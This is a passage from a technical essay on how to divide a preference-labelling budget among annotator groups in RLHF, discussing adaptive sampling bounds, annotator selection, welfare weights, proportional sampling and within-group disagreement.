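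The distance between subgroups in the model's internal representation, measured among examples with the same label, was a better predictor. Two groups that judge the same pairs in opposite ways would be far apart by this measure, because the first response wins in different pairs for each group. A pilot could measure this distance before the developer pays for a targeted second round. If the groups' choices look alike, the majority's labels may serve the minority nearly as well as its own.

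### How much adaptive sampling can save

In multi-distribution learning, a learner trains one predictor to do well on each of k data distributions and chooses during training which of them to sample. If it samples them all equally, it needs on the order of dk/ε² samples to reach an error of ε, where d measures the complexity of the predictors. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives an adaptive algorithm that needs only (d + k)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and k = 100, this is about 90 times fewer samples.

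The algorithm saves samples by training on a mixture of the distributions instead of learning each one separately, and it keeps shifting the mixture towards those with the largest errors. Checking a fixed predictor on one distribution takes only about 1/ε² samples, however complex the class of predictors is. Preference data allow a similar shortcut, because a group can compare a candidate policy directly with the reference without revealing all its reward weights. But the theorem concerns errors that one can count, and does not immediately extend to rewards inferred from choices. It also requires a randomized predictor. A single deterministic predictor from the same class can need dk/ε² samples, which is a reason to allow the lotteries that Zhong and colleagues exclude from their analysis of rewards.

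Two rounds achieve only part of the possible saving in samples. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies the case in which a single predictor is perfect for every distribution. With r rounds, the number of samples grows like d·k^(c/r), where c is between 1 and 2. The paper's hard case shows that more rounds help when nobody knows in advance which groups need the most samples. For example, of 100 groups, one might need d samples, ten might need d/10 and the other 89 might need d/100.

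- With three rounds, the learner draws d/100 from every group, then d/10 from each of the 11 groups still unresolved, then d from the last one, for a total of about 3d.
- With two rounds it must skip a step, and the total is at least 11d.
- With one round it must draw d from every group, for a total of 100d.

No single predictor is perfect for groups with conflicting preferences. In this harder case, the algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues achieves the optimal number of samples in about √k rounds. A developer who chooses the pairs may need fewer rounds, because they can compute the coverage of any candidate policy without waiting for labels.

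### Choosing the annotator as well as the question

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes data collection as a joint choice of comparison and annotator. The method of Liu, Shi and Sun does exactly this. At each step it considers every available pair and annotator, and picks the combination that most increases the determinant of the information matrix. A comparison with feature difference z adds

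β² · s(β·θ·z) · zzᵀ

to that matrix, where s is the slope of the logistic function and β is the annotator's "rationality", which measures how consistently they choose the response with the higher reward.

A more consistent annotator can be less informative. For a pair with a reward gap of 3, an annotator with β = 2 provides less than a quarter of the information that one with β = 1 does, because the annotator with β = 2 almost always gives the same answer.

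In a simulation with five features, 20 annotators and 1,000 comparisons, choosing both the pair and the annotator gave an average estimation error of 1.25, compared with 1.48 for choosing only the pair, 2.16 for choosing only the annotator and 3.30 for choosing at random. If errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, random choice would need about seven times as many comparisons to match choosing both. The gain on real data was much smaller. With 5,000 comparisons from PRISM, reward models trained on the selected data picked responses that people had rated 69.7 on average, compared with 68.7 for random selection and 66.2 for an earlier active method.

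This method assumes that everyone has the same reward function, which is a serious flaw when groups disagree. If a minority's choices contradict the shared reward, the best-fitting value of their rationality β is near zero. The factor β² then makes the minority's answers look uninformative, so the algorithm stops collecting them. To avoid this, a developer would have to keep a separate information matrix for each party and choose the comparison that most reduces the welfare bound.

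Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a welfare function to choose which labels to collect. A language model first predicts how each of many simulated people would judge each pair, and the developer can replace a fixed share of these predictions with true labels. Other models estimate where the predictions are wrong, and the algorithm picks the replacements that most increase welfare, calculated from the accuracy of each person's labels. One parameter gives a designated group extra weight, and another gives priority to people with inaccurate labels.

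When 20 per cent of comparisons had true labels, the trained model closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap between training on predictions alone and training on true labels alone. A method that used the same welfare weights but selected labels by the model's uncertainty closed 40 to 49 per cent. Small changes in the weights could shift much of the labelling budget between groups. Doubling the weight of a group with 10 per cent of the people gave it more than a third of the labels, whereas the two-thirds rule would raise its share only to about 15 per cent. The shift is larger here because each label removes one predicted error, while the two-thirds rule assumes that each additional label helps less than the last.

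The developer's priorities about whose labels to buy had little effect on the final model. Across four settings of the welfare parameters, no measure of its accuracy for the people in the training data changed by more than 0.13 percentage points, but better selection of labels gained at least 0.37 points over random choice. The people were synthetic and shared one model, which may have spread the benefit of each label across all of them.

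### The case for sampling in proportion

Proportional sampling is sometimes the better choice. In the table above, it needs about 39 per cent more comparisons than the best division to reach the same population-weighted average, but only 7 per cent more if both groups have the same coefficient. A developer who cares about the average person may reasonably collect the extra comparisons in exchange for a simpler procedure that does not rely on estimates of c_m.

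A random sample also includes groups that nobody thought to define, roughly in proportion to their size. If the developer reserves 90 per cent of the labels for one named minority, all the unnamed groups within the majority share the remaining 10 per cent.

Oversampling is also risky when the training method ignores party labels, because whoever supplies the most comparisons then has the most influence. Reweighting corrects this but makes the sample less informative about the population average. If 90 per cent of the data come from a 5 per cent minority, the reweighted sample is only as informative about that average as a proportional sample 11 per cent of its size. If the minority supplies 23 per cent of the data, the figure is 85 per cent.

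Oversampling small groups also raises a question of legitimacy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotation as an extension of the designers' judgement, as evidence and as an exercise of authority, and asks whether annotators should be a random or a representative sample. If comparisons are evidence about what each group wants, collecting more where the evidence is weak makes sense. If annotators act more like voters, people may object to a panel in which 5 per cent of the population hold 90 per cent of the seats, even if the algorithm later corrects for the imbalance.

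The developer can combine the two methods by spending half of the budget in proportion to population and half by the rule for the largest error. Every group then gets at least half of the labels that either method alone would give it, so its error is at most √2 times as large as under either. In the example, the minority supplies 47.5 per cent of the labels. Compared with purely proportional sampling, the largest error falls from 13.4 to 4.4, and the population-weighted average error falls from 1.65 to 1.53.

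### Limits set by the people in a group

A small group may not have enough annotators to supply its share. In the example, a 90 per cent share requires each minority member to make 171 times as many comparisons as each majority member. Choosing better pairs can reduce this ratio to 19 if it lowers the minority's coefficient to 1. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can subject people to surveillance or bypass their consent. They also point out that more data will not help a group if the labels or the model misrepresent it.

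Asking the same few people more questions soon stops helping if members of the group disagree. Suppose ten annotators make 67 comparisons each, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1 because of that person's individual tastes. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 670 comparisons are worth

670 / (1 + 66 · 0.1) ≈ 88

independent ones. If each annotator makes twice as many, the figure rises only to 94. With twice as many annotators, it rises to 176. The n_m in the allocation formulas should be this effective number, and a developer should recruit new people from a small group before giving the existing ones more work.

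Disagreement within a group is also a reason to divide it into smaller parties, but each party then has less data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the same dilemma, where narrow clusters of annotators have too little data and broad ones hide differences. If the minority consists of four subgroups, each with c = 3, reducing every subgroup's error to e takes 36/e² comparisons in total instead of 9/e².

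Whether to split a group depends on how much its subgroups differ. Suppose a group with c = 3 has made n comparisons, half from each of two equal subgroups, and one subgroup's value for a policy is D above the group's average while the other's is D below. Treating them as one party gives each subgroup an error of up to 3K/√n + D. Splitting them changes this bound to 3K/√(n/2), or about 4.24K/√n, so the split lowers the bound when D exceeds about 1.24K/√n. With K = 4, that threshold is about 0.25 for 400 comparisons and 0.06 for 6,400, so a developer can start with broad groups and divide them as data accumulate.
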